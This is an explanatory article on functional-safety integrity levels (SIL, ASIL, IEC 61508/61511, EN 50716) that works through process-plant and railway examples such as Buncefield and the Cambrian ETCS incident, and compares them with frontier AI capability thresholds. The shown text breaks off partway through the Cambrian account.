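# Safety integrity levels in rail, automotive, process and medical standards, compared with capability thresholds for frontier AI

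## What an integrity level is and what a frontier safety framework is

An integrity level is a grade that engineers assign to a safety function, or to the software behind it. It reflects how much can go wrong if the function fails and how rigorously they must build it. The best-known scale is the Safety Integrity Level, or SIL, which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Process plants and railways use SILs, car makers use a lettered version, and makers of medical software sort their programs into three classes. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published grading schemes known as frontier safety frameworks. Most describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them.

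### A boiler and its cut-out

A steam boiler heats water in a closed vessel, which bursts if the pressure exceeds what it can hold. Overpressure is the hazard, meaning the situation that could lead to harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines risk in *ALARP "at a glance"* as the likelihood that a hazard will cause its adverse effects, together with a measure of the effect. Two boilers with the same chance of bursting therefore carry different risks if one stands in an empty yard and the other under a school.

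The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Low-Pressure Boilers* requires an automatically controlled steam boiler to have two separate pressure devices. An operating control adjusts the fuel to keep the pressure below 15 pounds per square inch. A high-limit control acts only if the pressure reaches a set maximum. It then shuts off the fuel, and the boiler stays off until somebody resets it by hand.

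The high-limit control performs a safety function, which is an action that prevents or limits a particular hazard. Integrity levels belong to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Thicker steel would also make the boiler safer, but this isn't functional safety because the steel doesn't respond to an input. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes the same distinction between a sensor that switches off an overheating motor and insulation that withstands the heat.

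Engineers use a hazard analysis to specify what such a function must do, and a risk assessment to specify how likely it must be to do it. In IEC's worked example, a machine has a spinning blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 millimetres must stop the blade within one second, and the function must meet SIL 2. The required level would be higher if the possible injury were worse or the blade were cleaned more often. CEA's British trade guidance, *BG01 Guidance on the safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), likewise tells boiler designers to state a SIL for each safety function in a new safety system and to describe how they will achieve it.

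A running boiler always carries some risk. Tolerable risk is the frequency of a given harm that a regulator, operator or society accepts. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives rough figures for one person's risk of death in one year. Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, HSE will normally rule the activity out. Below 1 in a million, it would not usually ask for further reductions. In between, the owner must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the gain justifies. HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that risks rarely reach the upper limits. The death rate among British construction workers in 1999/2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000. If a boiler with only its operating control would exceed the tolerable figure, the cut-out has to bring the risk down to it. The cut-out's SIL, which corresponds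 to a band of failure probabilities, expresses how dependable it must be to do so.

### Random and systematic failure

A cut-out can fail in two different ways. One is random failure. For example, years of sparking can weld the contacts of an old-fashioned pressure switch together, so that it no longer opens. Nobody can tell which switch will stick next, but the rate is easy to estimate. If a thousand switches run for ten years and twenty stick, the rate is one failure per 500 switch-years. Adding a second switch helps a great deal, because two switches will rarely stick at the same time.

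Suppose a small computer replaces the switch. Its program ignores the pressure sensor for two minutes after start-up, while the sensor warms up. The programmer has not considered that a brief power cut could restart the computer when the boiler is already near its limit. If that happens, the boiler has no cut-out for those two minutes. The same thing will happen after every such power cut, on every boiler that runs the program. A second computer with the same program gives no protection during that time, because it restarts at the same moment and also ignores the sensor for two minutes. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification, design or operation and recurs whenever its conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work, likewise attributes random hardware failures to wear and tear, and systematic failures to errors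 of specification and design.

Hardware can fail in both ways. Software can fail only in the second, since a program does not wear out.

### Why software gets a grade in place of a measured rate

In a sense the faulty boiler program does have a failure rate, which is the rate of power cuts at dangerous moments. But an engineer could calculate that rate only by knowing about the fault, and would then fix it. For mistakes nobody has found, the only remaining way to estimate a failure rate is to run the program for a long time and count the failures.

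If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure in ten thousand hours, that means 30,000 hours, or about four months on ten test rigs. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) puts the practical limit of testing before release at roughly this point, between one failure in a thousand hours and one in ten thousand.

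The target for the most critical aircraft software is far stricter, at one failure in a billion flying hours, and the same calculation gives about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli used this reasoning to reach the conclusion in their title, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Habli and colleagues cite Butler and Finelli's estimate of 114,155 years, which is a billion hours of running. Even a thousand rigs in parallel would need more than a century. Experience in service can support stronger figures, but it comes only after approval, and the evidence is needed before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of software in the most critical roles usually do not rigorously demonstrate that they have met the target.

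The standards therefore focused on how the developers worked, which an assessor can inspect. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes a SIL as the narrow middle of a bow tie. The risk assessment narrows to a single level, which then widens into tables of methods, techniques and management processes that the developers must use. SIL 1 calls for sound ordinary practice: a quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough verification, and independent assessment. Higher levels add to that. Rigor costs money, and a company can use the level to decide where to spend it. *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, by Brazendale and Lloyd, outlines an initiative by the HSE, the British regulator, to introduce integrity levels for software.

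Test coverage shows what "more rigor" means. In DO-178C, the aviation software standard, the levels run the other way, from E up to A. Suppose the boiler program closes the fuel valve if more than two minutes have passed since start-up and the pressure is above the limit. At level C, tests must execute every statement at least once, and a single test with high pressure after the warm-up does that. At level B, tests must also produce both outcomes of each decision, so the tester adds a run at low pressure. At level A, the tester must also show that each condition on its own can change the outcome. That requires a run with high pressure during the first two minutes, in which the valve stays open. This run reveals the mistake if somebody recognises it as one. If the written specification includes the delay, the test passes, which is one reason the standards also set stricter requirements at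 higher levels for reviewing specifications and for the independence of the reviewers.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 still recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, although the standard recognises that very high reliability is hard to show that way.

How well rigor works as a substitute is an open question. Redmill points out that the choice of methods for each level rests on value judgements, that following them does not guarantee the target failure rate, and that even a developer who had reached the target could not prove it. Habli and colleagues quote John McDermid, another specialist in software safety, who found in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels yield software with fewer failures, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. According to Habli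 and colleagues, substituting rigor for a failure rate changes the developer's claim from how often a function will fail to how much confidence people are entitled to have in it. They would close this gap with an explicit argument about the product itself, showing why the particular evidence supports the particular safety function. Engineers call the full version a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

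### IEC 61508 and its relatives

The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. It covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, and it is meant to be a basis for other committees' standards. Process plants have their own version, IEC 61511. European railways have a group of standards that use the same four SILs, and EN 50716 now covers the software. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for cars and replaces the SIL with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D.

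Medical device makers follow a separate standard for software, IEC 62304, which has three classes based on the injury a failure could cause, although IEC's 2004 guide listed medical equipment among the sectors that might draw on IEC 61508.

A label such as "SIL 3" means little without the name of the standard, because standards derive integrity levels in different ways. Redmill compared three documents that used integrity levels around 2000 and found that each derived them differently. IEC 61508 started from the amount of risk reduction needed, a British motor-industry guideline from how controllable the car would be after a failure, and a British defence standard from both the severity of the accident and the probability of failure.

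### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and responding to the results. The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to catastrophe, such as a novice using it to make a biological weapon. It uses the threat model to define a capability threshold, an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give people with only a basic technical background significant help with such a weapon. The developer then tests the model, trying to draw out everything it can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, typically tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limits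 on what users can get from it. Many of the policies commit the developer not to proceed if adequate safeguards are not ready.

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research were the most common concerns. Each company uses its own terms. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical.

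### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Schemes this varied are easier to compare if each one faces the same questions.

Schemes differ in what they grade. In the boiler example, the SIL applies to a single function, shutting off the fuel when the pressure is too high, and the boiler as a whole has no SIL. Equipment can also be graded according to the functions it performs. Under IEC 61508, if one system performs several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent of each other, the strictest level required by any of them applies to the whole system. In other schemes, the grade may apply to a piece of software, an AI model or a set of safeguards.

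The cut-out's grade depends on how severe a burst would be and how often people would be exposed to one. Other schemes add a driver's chance of regaining control, or use only the worst injury. In most frontier safety frameworks, the main input is what a model can do in tests.

A grade may require meeting a numerical failure rate, using development methods listed in a table, meeting a security standard, or not releasing the product. It also matters whether the requirement is specific enough for an outsider to tell when somebody has not met it.

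Safety rules differ in who does the checking. California requires the employer to arrange for a responsible person familiar with burner controls to check a low-pressure boiler before it goes into service. Elsewhere the checker may be a colleague from another department, a certification body or a regulator. All twelve AI policies that METR surveyed provide for some oversight, which may be internal, external or both.

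## Process plants: setting a level from the gap between actual and tolerable risk

In refineries, chemical works and fuel depots, a SIL is a measure of how much a safety function must reduce risk. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the function, decide how often they could tolerate it, and divide the first figure by the second. If the accident would happen 500 times as often as is tolerable, the function must cut its frequency by a factor of at least 500, which falls in the range for SIL 2. Both IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, use this method.

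### From the hazard to the level

Engineers first study what could go wrong. Under IEC (2003), the first edition of the IEC 61511 requirements, the study must describe each hazardous event, its causes (including human error), its consequences and its likelihood. The engineers then list the protection layers, which are the separate safeguards between a cause and the harm, such as an alarm or a relief valve. Each layer provides part of the risk reduction. An automatic safety function, which engineers often call a trip, must provide the rest, and the amount it must provide sets its SIL.

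The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), does not prescribe a SIL for any particular application. The level depends on the site and the tolerable frequency, which comes from the company and national law.

The standards define each level by two failure figures. The table also gives the risk reduction that corresponds to the first.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
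|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand applies to a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a trip that closes a valve when a tank is nearly full. The hourly rate applies to a function that has to work all the time, such as a control that keeps the fuel and air in a furnace from forming an explosive mixture. IEC 61508 also uses the hourly rate for functions that have to act more than once a year. Both figures include only dangerous failures, which stop the function from acting. They exclude failures such as a trip that closes the valve for no reason, which costs money but leaves the tank safe.

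A trip's failure probability depends partly on how often somebody tests it, because a stuck valve looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Suppose a valve sticks once per million hours on average, and a technician tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours). The probability that it is stuck at a random moment is about half the rate times the interval, or ½ × 0.000001 × 8,760 = 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. If the technician tests it only every four years, the probability rises to about 0.018, and the valve reaches only SIL 1.

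### A worked example

Large plants most often calculate the gap with a layer-of-protection analysis. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces the method to the 1990s, when Dow and other companies developed it with the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. Some of the companies wanted a quick way to find out which hazards needed a full risk calculation.

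Take a petrol tank that fills from a pipeline. A control system normally stops the flow at the right level, and it fails about 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm then alerts an operator, who fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10. If petrol overflows, the chance that the vapour ignites is 0.5. Without a trip, the expected frequency of an explosion is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years.

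The company tolerates 0.00001 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years. The trip may therefore fail on at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002 of demands, which is 1 in 500 and lies in the SIL 2 band. The company needs the exact figure as well as the level, because a trip that failed on 0.008 of demands would also qualify as SIL 2 but would leave explosions four times as frequent as the company tolerates.

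Each band is ten times as wide as the one below it, so a tenfold error in any input moves the answer by one level:

| Input changed | Explosions a year without the trip | Trip may fail on at most | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.002 of demands | SIL 2 |
| Alarm gives no protection (1 in place of 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.0002 of demands | SIL 3 |
| Ignition chance of 0.05 in place of 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.02 of demands | SIL 1 |

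Smaller errors can also change the required level. The limit of 0.002 is only twice the lower edge of the SIL 2 band, so a company that had underestimated the control failures by a factor of three would need SIL 3. Errors also multiply, so three inputs that are each half their true value make the risk look eight times smaller than it is.

Real tanks can overflow for several reasons, and the calculation has to add up the risk from each. Chambers works through a tank with five: a stuck level gauge, a delivery to the wrong tank, a miscalculation of the free space, a ship that sends too much petrol, and an inlet valve that will not close. The tank takes 50 deliveries a year, so if staff line up the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, the error happens 0.25 times a year. Chambers multiplies this by 0.8 for ignition, by 0.03 for the calm weather in which a large cloud can gather, and by 0.1 for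 each of three existing protection layers, which gives 0.000006 explosions a year from this cause.

The tolerable frequency in this example is 0.0000001 a year, because the explosion could reach the public. If the wrong-tank error were the only cause, a new trip could fail on up to 0.017 of demands, which is SIL 1. Considered separately, four of the five causes require SIL 1 and the valve failure requires no SIL. Together, they would produce about 0.000022 explosions a year without the trip, so it can fail on at most 0.0046 of demands, which is SIL 2. Chambers, who has reviewed such studies for some 20 years, has seen many that considered only one cause.

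### How much an ordinary control system can count for

The existing layers in these examples have round numbers partly because IEC 61511 limits the credit a company can take for control equipment not designed to a safety standard. Under the 2003 rules, a company may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the company also counts such a system as a protection layer, for instance through an alarm, it can claim only a risk reduction below ten. To claim more than ten, it has to design the system to IEC 61511.

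The limit applies to the whole control function. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives the example of a sensor, a controller and a valve with dangerous failure rates of 3.5, 1.5 and 5 per million hours. Each rate is below the limit, but their total of 10 per million hours is equal to it.

A control system can also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. If the petrol tank's alarm and controller read the same gauge, a stuck gauge disables both, so the company cannot count the alarm as protection against that cause. The trip then needs SIL 3, as in the second row of the table above. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 tightened the rule on counting such layers, according to *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from the process-safety consultancy Primatech. The company may count at most one layer that runs on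 ordinary control equipment when the control system is the initial cause, and at most two in other cases. Each must be separate from the cause and from any other such layer. A standby controller does not qualify, because one fault could stop both it and the main controller.

### Hardware fault tolerance

A low calculated failure probability isn't enough to reach a level. IEC 61511 also requires rigorous software development and a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults the equipment can suffer and still do its job. A single shut-off valve has a fault tolerance of zero, while two valves in series have a fault tolerance of one because either can stop the flow. Without this minimum, a company could justify a high level by quoting an optimistically low failure rate for a single valve.

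Duplicating a valve reduces risk less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest. If each valve fails on 1 demand in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But if 1 failure in 20 has a shared cause, such as the wrong grease in both valves, both fail on about 1 demand in 1,700. IEC 61511 therefore requires companies to assess common causes of failure across all their protection layers.

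Fault tolerance also affects whether a plant can keep running after someone discovers a fault. Under the 2003 rules, a plant with a working second valve may run during the repair if the repair takes no longer than the time assumed in the calculation. A plant that depends on a single valve must shut down or add other measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the trip did.

### Why SIL 4 usually leads to a redesign

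Suppose the petrol tank stands near houses and the company lowers its tolerable frequency to 0.0000001 a year, the figure in Chambers's example. The trip may now fail on at most 1 in 50,000 demands (0.00002), which is SIL 4. The trip is needed only when the control system and the alarm both fail, which should happen about once a century. At that rate, a trip that just met the target would fail once in five million years. No operating record could confirm such a figure, and a single shared fault or maintenance mistake could make it wrong.

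The first edition of the IEC standard described SIL 4 functions as rare in the process industry and required companies to avoid them where reasonably practicable, because that performance is so hard to achieve and maintain over a plant's life. If an analysis resulted in SIL 4, the company had to consider changing the process or adding protection layers. For the petrol tank, the company could accept only deliveries small enough to fit in the free space, which would remove most of the hazard. It could also add an independent layer that fails 1 time in 100. With that layer, the trip's limit would return to 0.002, and SIL 2 would be enough.

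The 2016 edition dropped the separate clause on SIL 4. Primatech attributes this to a prevailing view that process plants should not use SIL 4 functions, but SIL 4 is still the highest level the standard recognises. The changes listed in a companion report, IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), include requirements for any company that claims a total risk reduction factor above 10,000 from its instrumented safeguards. Splitting a SIL 4 task between two trips therefore does not avoid extra scrutiny.

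### Buncefield and the overfill studies

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The vapour formed a large cloud that exploded, and the fire burned for several days. According to UKOPA (2008), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, the official investigators recommended that similar sites fit an automatic system to prevent overfilling, physically and electrically separate from the tank's ordinary gauge. A task group from industry and the regulators proposed layer-of-protection analysis as the common method for setting the SIL, and companies had to complete their assessments by June 2007.

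Many companies therefore analysed much the same accident at about the same time. Chambers, Wilday and Turner examined 15 of these studies for the HSE, seven in detail, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009). They accepted the companies' descriptions of their sites at face value.

The most common weakness was poor data. All 15 studies used figures from example tables in IEC 61511 without properly justifying them for the site, and none explained how the analysts had looked for possible causes. Company A, which received kerosene and ethanol by ship, estimated how often a ship would bring too much ethanol. It multiplied 14 deliveries a year by error probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1, which gave a frequency of about once in 700,000 years. That calculation is valid only if the three errors are independent, and the reviewers suspected that Company A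 had also counted the operator's monitoring twice. Company A concluded that its existing alarms were sufficient, but the reviewers thought its frequencies were too low and wanted a more detailed check.

Company B, which stored petrol, was much less optimistic about its staff. Using a formal method for estimating human error, it expected them to miscalculate a tank's free space in about 5 of every 100 transfers, or nine times a year. The reviewers found this reasonable. But the company also counted two leak detectors that it had not yet installed. With them, it put the chance of missing an overflow at 0.019. Without them, the figure was 0.75, which is about 40 times higher and a bigger difference than a whole SIL band covers.

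Several studies claimed more for ordinary control equipment than the limits allow, and many failed to show that their protection layers were independent. Some counted low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody would be near the tank and again to argue that nobody would die. Company G reduced its estimate tenfold by taking credit for staff training and emergency procedures, and the reviewers wanted that credit removed. Only one of the 15 studies tested how its conclusion would change if an input were wrong.

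The inputs varied widely, with the total frequency of events that could start an overflow ranging from once in about 4,000 years to 12 times a year, and the probability of ignition from 0.03 to 0.9. The sites and fuels differed, so disagreement explains only part of this spread.

The recommendations were much more alike. Eleven studies recommended SIL 2, one recommended SIL 1 and three recommended no SIL. Yet the calculated gaps that Chambers and colleagues list in an appendix fit SIL 2 in only two of those eleven cases. Eight correspond to a lower level or none, and one corresponds to SIL 3. Some of the mismatch can be explained. Company B's gap corresponds to SIL 2 once the credit taken for missing detectors is removed. Company G's gap corresponds to SIL 3, but the reviewers accepted SIL 2 because other inputs looked too pessimistic. Still, the pattern suggests that caution after Buncefield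 influenced many of the recommendations at least as much as the calculations did. The reviewers approved of the general preference for high-integrity systems, given how weak the analyses were.

### Guidance, calibration and review

In December 2009 a joint group from industry and the regulators published detailed guidance in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which added all the causes together. The regulators then asked companies for new studies, and Chambers and Pearson report that these still had problems with data, human error and independence. One engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. Other studies took ignition probabilities from blowouts on offshore platforms. A better method in the guidance was to estimate the area a vapour cloud could cover, about 250 metres around the tank at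 Buncefield, and count the ignition sources inside it.

Neither group of reviewers had several teams assess the same tank, so their work is better evidence of common errors than of how much competent analysts would disagree.

Some companies use a risk graph instead of explicit multiplication. The team chooses a category for the severity of the accident, how often people are present, whether they could escape and how often the function would have to act, and the graph gives the SIL for that combination. Because people can mean different things by "rare", the company calibrates the graph by assigning each category a numerical range, so that the resulting levels meet its tolerable frequency. IEC (2016) gives an example calibration and advice on who should be on the team and how to document the result. Calibration makes different teams' answers easier to compare, but it doesn't correct a wrong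 estimate of how often a gauge sticks.

Primatech notes that the 2016 edition also requires companies to document the competence of everyone involved, including those who carry out the risk assessment. The edition recommends a human reliability analysis whenever a company claims that an operator's action reduces the risk more than tenfold. The industry is still revising its advice, and EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published a second edition of its guide *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* in September 2025.

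Someone independent of the project also has to assess the safety system before the hazard is present. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reproduces IEC guidance, describes this assessment as subjective and recommends detailed criteria, possibly as checklists. It also advises companies to compare their assumptions with experience once the plant is running. In the worked example, the petrol tank's trip is expected to act about once a century. If it acts twice in five years, the company has probably underestimated the risk and may need to raise the SIL.

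## Railways: hazard rates, software tables and independent assessors

Railway signalling works whenever trains run, and one wrong command can be dangerous immediately, whereas the trip on a petrol tank may go decades without having to act. Railway engineers therefore begin with a tolerable hazard rate, the number of times per hour they will accept a particular hazard. They divide that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard, and each function's share determines its SIL.

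### From a hazard rate to a level

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, divides railway functional safety among three standards. EN 50126 covers hazard analysis and the choice of levels, EN 50129 electronic signalling systems and the evidence for accepting them, and EN 50716 software. Together they are the railway counterpart of IEC 61508, according to CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026). EN 50716 replaced the better-known EN 50128, which national standards bodies had to withdraw by 30 October 2026.

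The European Train Control System (ETCS) sends each train its permitted speed by radio and checks whether the driver keeps to it. Its core hazard is a train exceeding the safe speed or distance. After part of the system failed in Wales, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) had to work out what safety integrity level (SIL) the system required. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) quotes the European rules, which allow the core hazard to occur 2 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour for each train. The onboard and trackside equipment each have a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 4.

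Even at such small rates, the core hazard would arise about once a century on a network where 1,000 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, a total of five million train-hours annually.

Under the European guide *Railway applications*, the supplier continues the division within its own equipment by sharing out each hazard's rate among the functions and using a table to find the SIL for each function. It then divides the rates again to get failure rates for individual pieces of equipment. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give the rates for each level in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, and these are the same hourly bands as in IEC 61508. The last column converts them into years.

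| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour, for one function | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3. An interlocking prevents the signalling from giving two trains conflicting routes. If it fails, two full trains can collide, whereas a door that opens at the wrong moment mainly endangers the people beside it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, describe SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years. That is true only near the strict end of the range of failure rates that SIL 4 allows, and a function at the other end could fail nine times as often and still qualify.

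CENELEC's *EN 50126-2* (2017) allows engineers to assign a SIL only to electronic functions, so a signaller's check of a screen has no SIL, however much the safety of the line depends on it.

### What the level requires of the software

For software, the level determines which column applies in a set of tables. The tables in CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023) have five columns, one for each SIL and one for Basic Integrity, a lower grade. Each row is a technique, and each cell marks it as mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R) or not recommended (NR), or has a dash if the standard takes no position. A developer must explain in writing what replaces any highly recommended technique they leave out, and why they use any technique marked as not recommended.

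Three rows from the 2011 edition of EN 50128 show how the marks change:

| Technique | SIL 0 (now Basic Integrity) | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | R | HR | HR | M | M |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR | HR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

Traceability is a record that links every requirement to the design, code and tests that deal with it. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program matches its specification. Dynamic reconfiguration means the software rearranges itself while running, for instance to work around a broken component. This makes the software's behaviour hard to check in advance.

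SIL 1 and SIL 2 have the same marks in this table, and so do SIL 3 and SIL 4. CENELEC confirms that the required techniques follow this pattern throughout EN 50716. The software tables therefore have only three grades of rigor, although the hazard rates distinguish four SILs.

The tables also list approved combinations of techniques. Under the 2011 rules, an assessor has to accept an approved combination and checks only whether the developer applied it correctly. This makes the requirement specific enough for an outsider to inspect, but discourages the assessor from asking whether the combination suits the product.

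Railway engineers use formal methods, mathematical techniques that include formal proof, in practice. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), one urban signalling system developed with a formal method called B now runs on more than 100 metro lines. A European project, 4SECURail, projected that formal methods would save about five times what they cost.

CENELEC's EN 50716 acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults, especially in its specification and design.

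### Who may check whom

A designer decides how the software will work, and an implementer writes it. A verifier checks the output of each stage against the stage before, so that the design matches the requirements and the code matches the design. A validator then checks the finished software against the original requirements. Finally, an assessor judges whether the software meets those requirements and is fit for its intended use.

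The Chinese text *软件管理与组织* ("Software management and organisation") gives rules on these roles that match those in EN 50128. The assessor must be organisationally independent of everyone else, including the project manager, but the others may all work for the same organisation. The validator may also act as verifier, but only if the assessor approves and a second person, as independent as the validator, reviews the verification documents.

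That exception applies at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where the verifier and the validator are normally two people and the validator does not report to the project manager. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, one person may do both jobs. At every SIL, the people who designed and wrote a component are not allowed to verify or validate it.

IEC 61508 has a similar scale for its own assessors. According to the certification company Intertek (2026), separate roles and peer review within a company may be enough at the lower levels, while higher levels increasingly call for separate management and a separate organisation.

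### How much running would demonstrate a level

A railway could try to confirm a SIL 4 rate by running the software and counting failures. For 95 percent confidence, the software would have to run without failure for about three times the target interval, or three billion hours for a rate of one failure in a billion hours. If it failed once during the test, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

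Trains accumulate hours faster than test rigs do, but a fleet of 10,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would still need 60 years to reach three billion hours. The fleet could demonstrate the lenient end of SIL 4, one failure in 100 million hours, in six years. The software would have to stay the same throughout, because a new version can contain a new mistake, and the trains would have to meet the same conditions as on the line where the railway wanted to use the result. The method works well at the bottom of the scale, where a hundred trains could demonstrate the lenient end of SIL 1 in about seven months.

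According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another *s* hours at t ÷ (t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 10,000 is even, but the chance of surviving another million is only about 1 percent. To be confident of a billion hours, the person would need to have been nearly certain of the system's reliability before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process, a formal proof or experience with earlier products could justify that much certainty.

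Butler and Finelli rejected redundancy as a way to avoid long tests, because nobody can assume that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they have never met. The only direct way to find out how often both programs fail together is to run the pair and count, which takes as long as testing a single program with the same target.

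### Whether the techniques produce the rate

The claim therefore depends on the tables, and critics such as Redmill and McDermid doubt that the tables can support it. McDermid and his colleague David Pumfrey complained that there are no data linking the prescribed techniques to failure rates. Such data would be hard to obtain at the top levels, because comparing the failure rates of SIL 3 and SIL 4 software would require the same impossibly long tests.

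The tables give the critics another argument. The tolerable rate at SIL 4 is a tenth of the rate at SIL 3, yet the required software techniques are the same for both. If the techniques determined the failure rate, software at the two levels would fail equally often.

Defenders can reply that the number was never meant for software. The ETCS rules explicitly apply the rate of 10⁻⁹ to random failures, while the techniques deal with systematic failures, for which nobody claims a figure. This answers the charge of false precision, but a total that leaves out programmers' mistakes understates the risk to passengers, who are in the same danger whether a chip or a programmer caused it.

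A more modest defence is that the levels direct effort to the functions that carry the most risk. The case for ranking functions this way is much stronger than the case for any particular failure rate. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, compared schemes in several industries. They reported a consensus that engineers can meaningfully match the rigor of a system's development to the trust it needs, at least for accidental faults. They also noted that once a function has a level, its developers know which general requirements apply without arguing the question again for every project. Agreement among practitioners is weak evidence that the techniques work, but it explains why the levels have survived the criticism.

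Rigor also cannot make up for incomplete requirements. iESM, which publishes guidance on railway safety management, warns that attention to systematic failures does not make a system safe unless somebody has defined the right safety requirements. A requirement that nobody had written down was central to an incident in Wales in 2017.

### The Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast and have used ETCS since 2011 as a British pilot. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its speed limit and how far it may go. Restarting this computer erased temporary speed restrictions from its memory, but not permanent limits. Signallers entered and viewed the temporary restrictions on a second system, which kept a copy and was supposed to reload them after a restart.

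Just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted itself. It was designed to do this as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen, and it did so 10 to 12 times a year. This time the reload failed, but the signallers' screen showed all seven temporary restrictions in green, and the button for resuming service became active. The procedure was to compare the screen with a printed list and then press the button, and nothing on the screen gave the signallers a reason not to press it.

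The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h, though nobody was hurt. The restriction was there to give people using a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. The driver reported a fault with the display in the cab, and staff discovered that the restrictions were missing.

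The rules required protection against excessive speed to meet SIL 4, including for temporary speed restrictions, and RAIB did not dispute that level. But the system that stored and reloaded these restrictions had been designed only to SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to provide the remaining protection.

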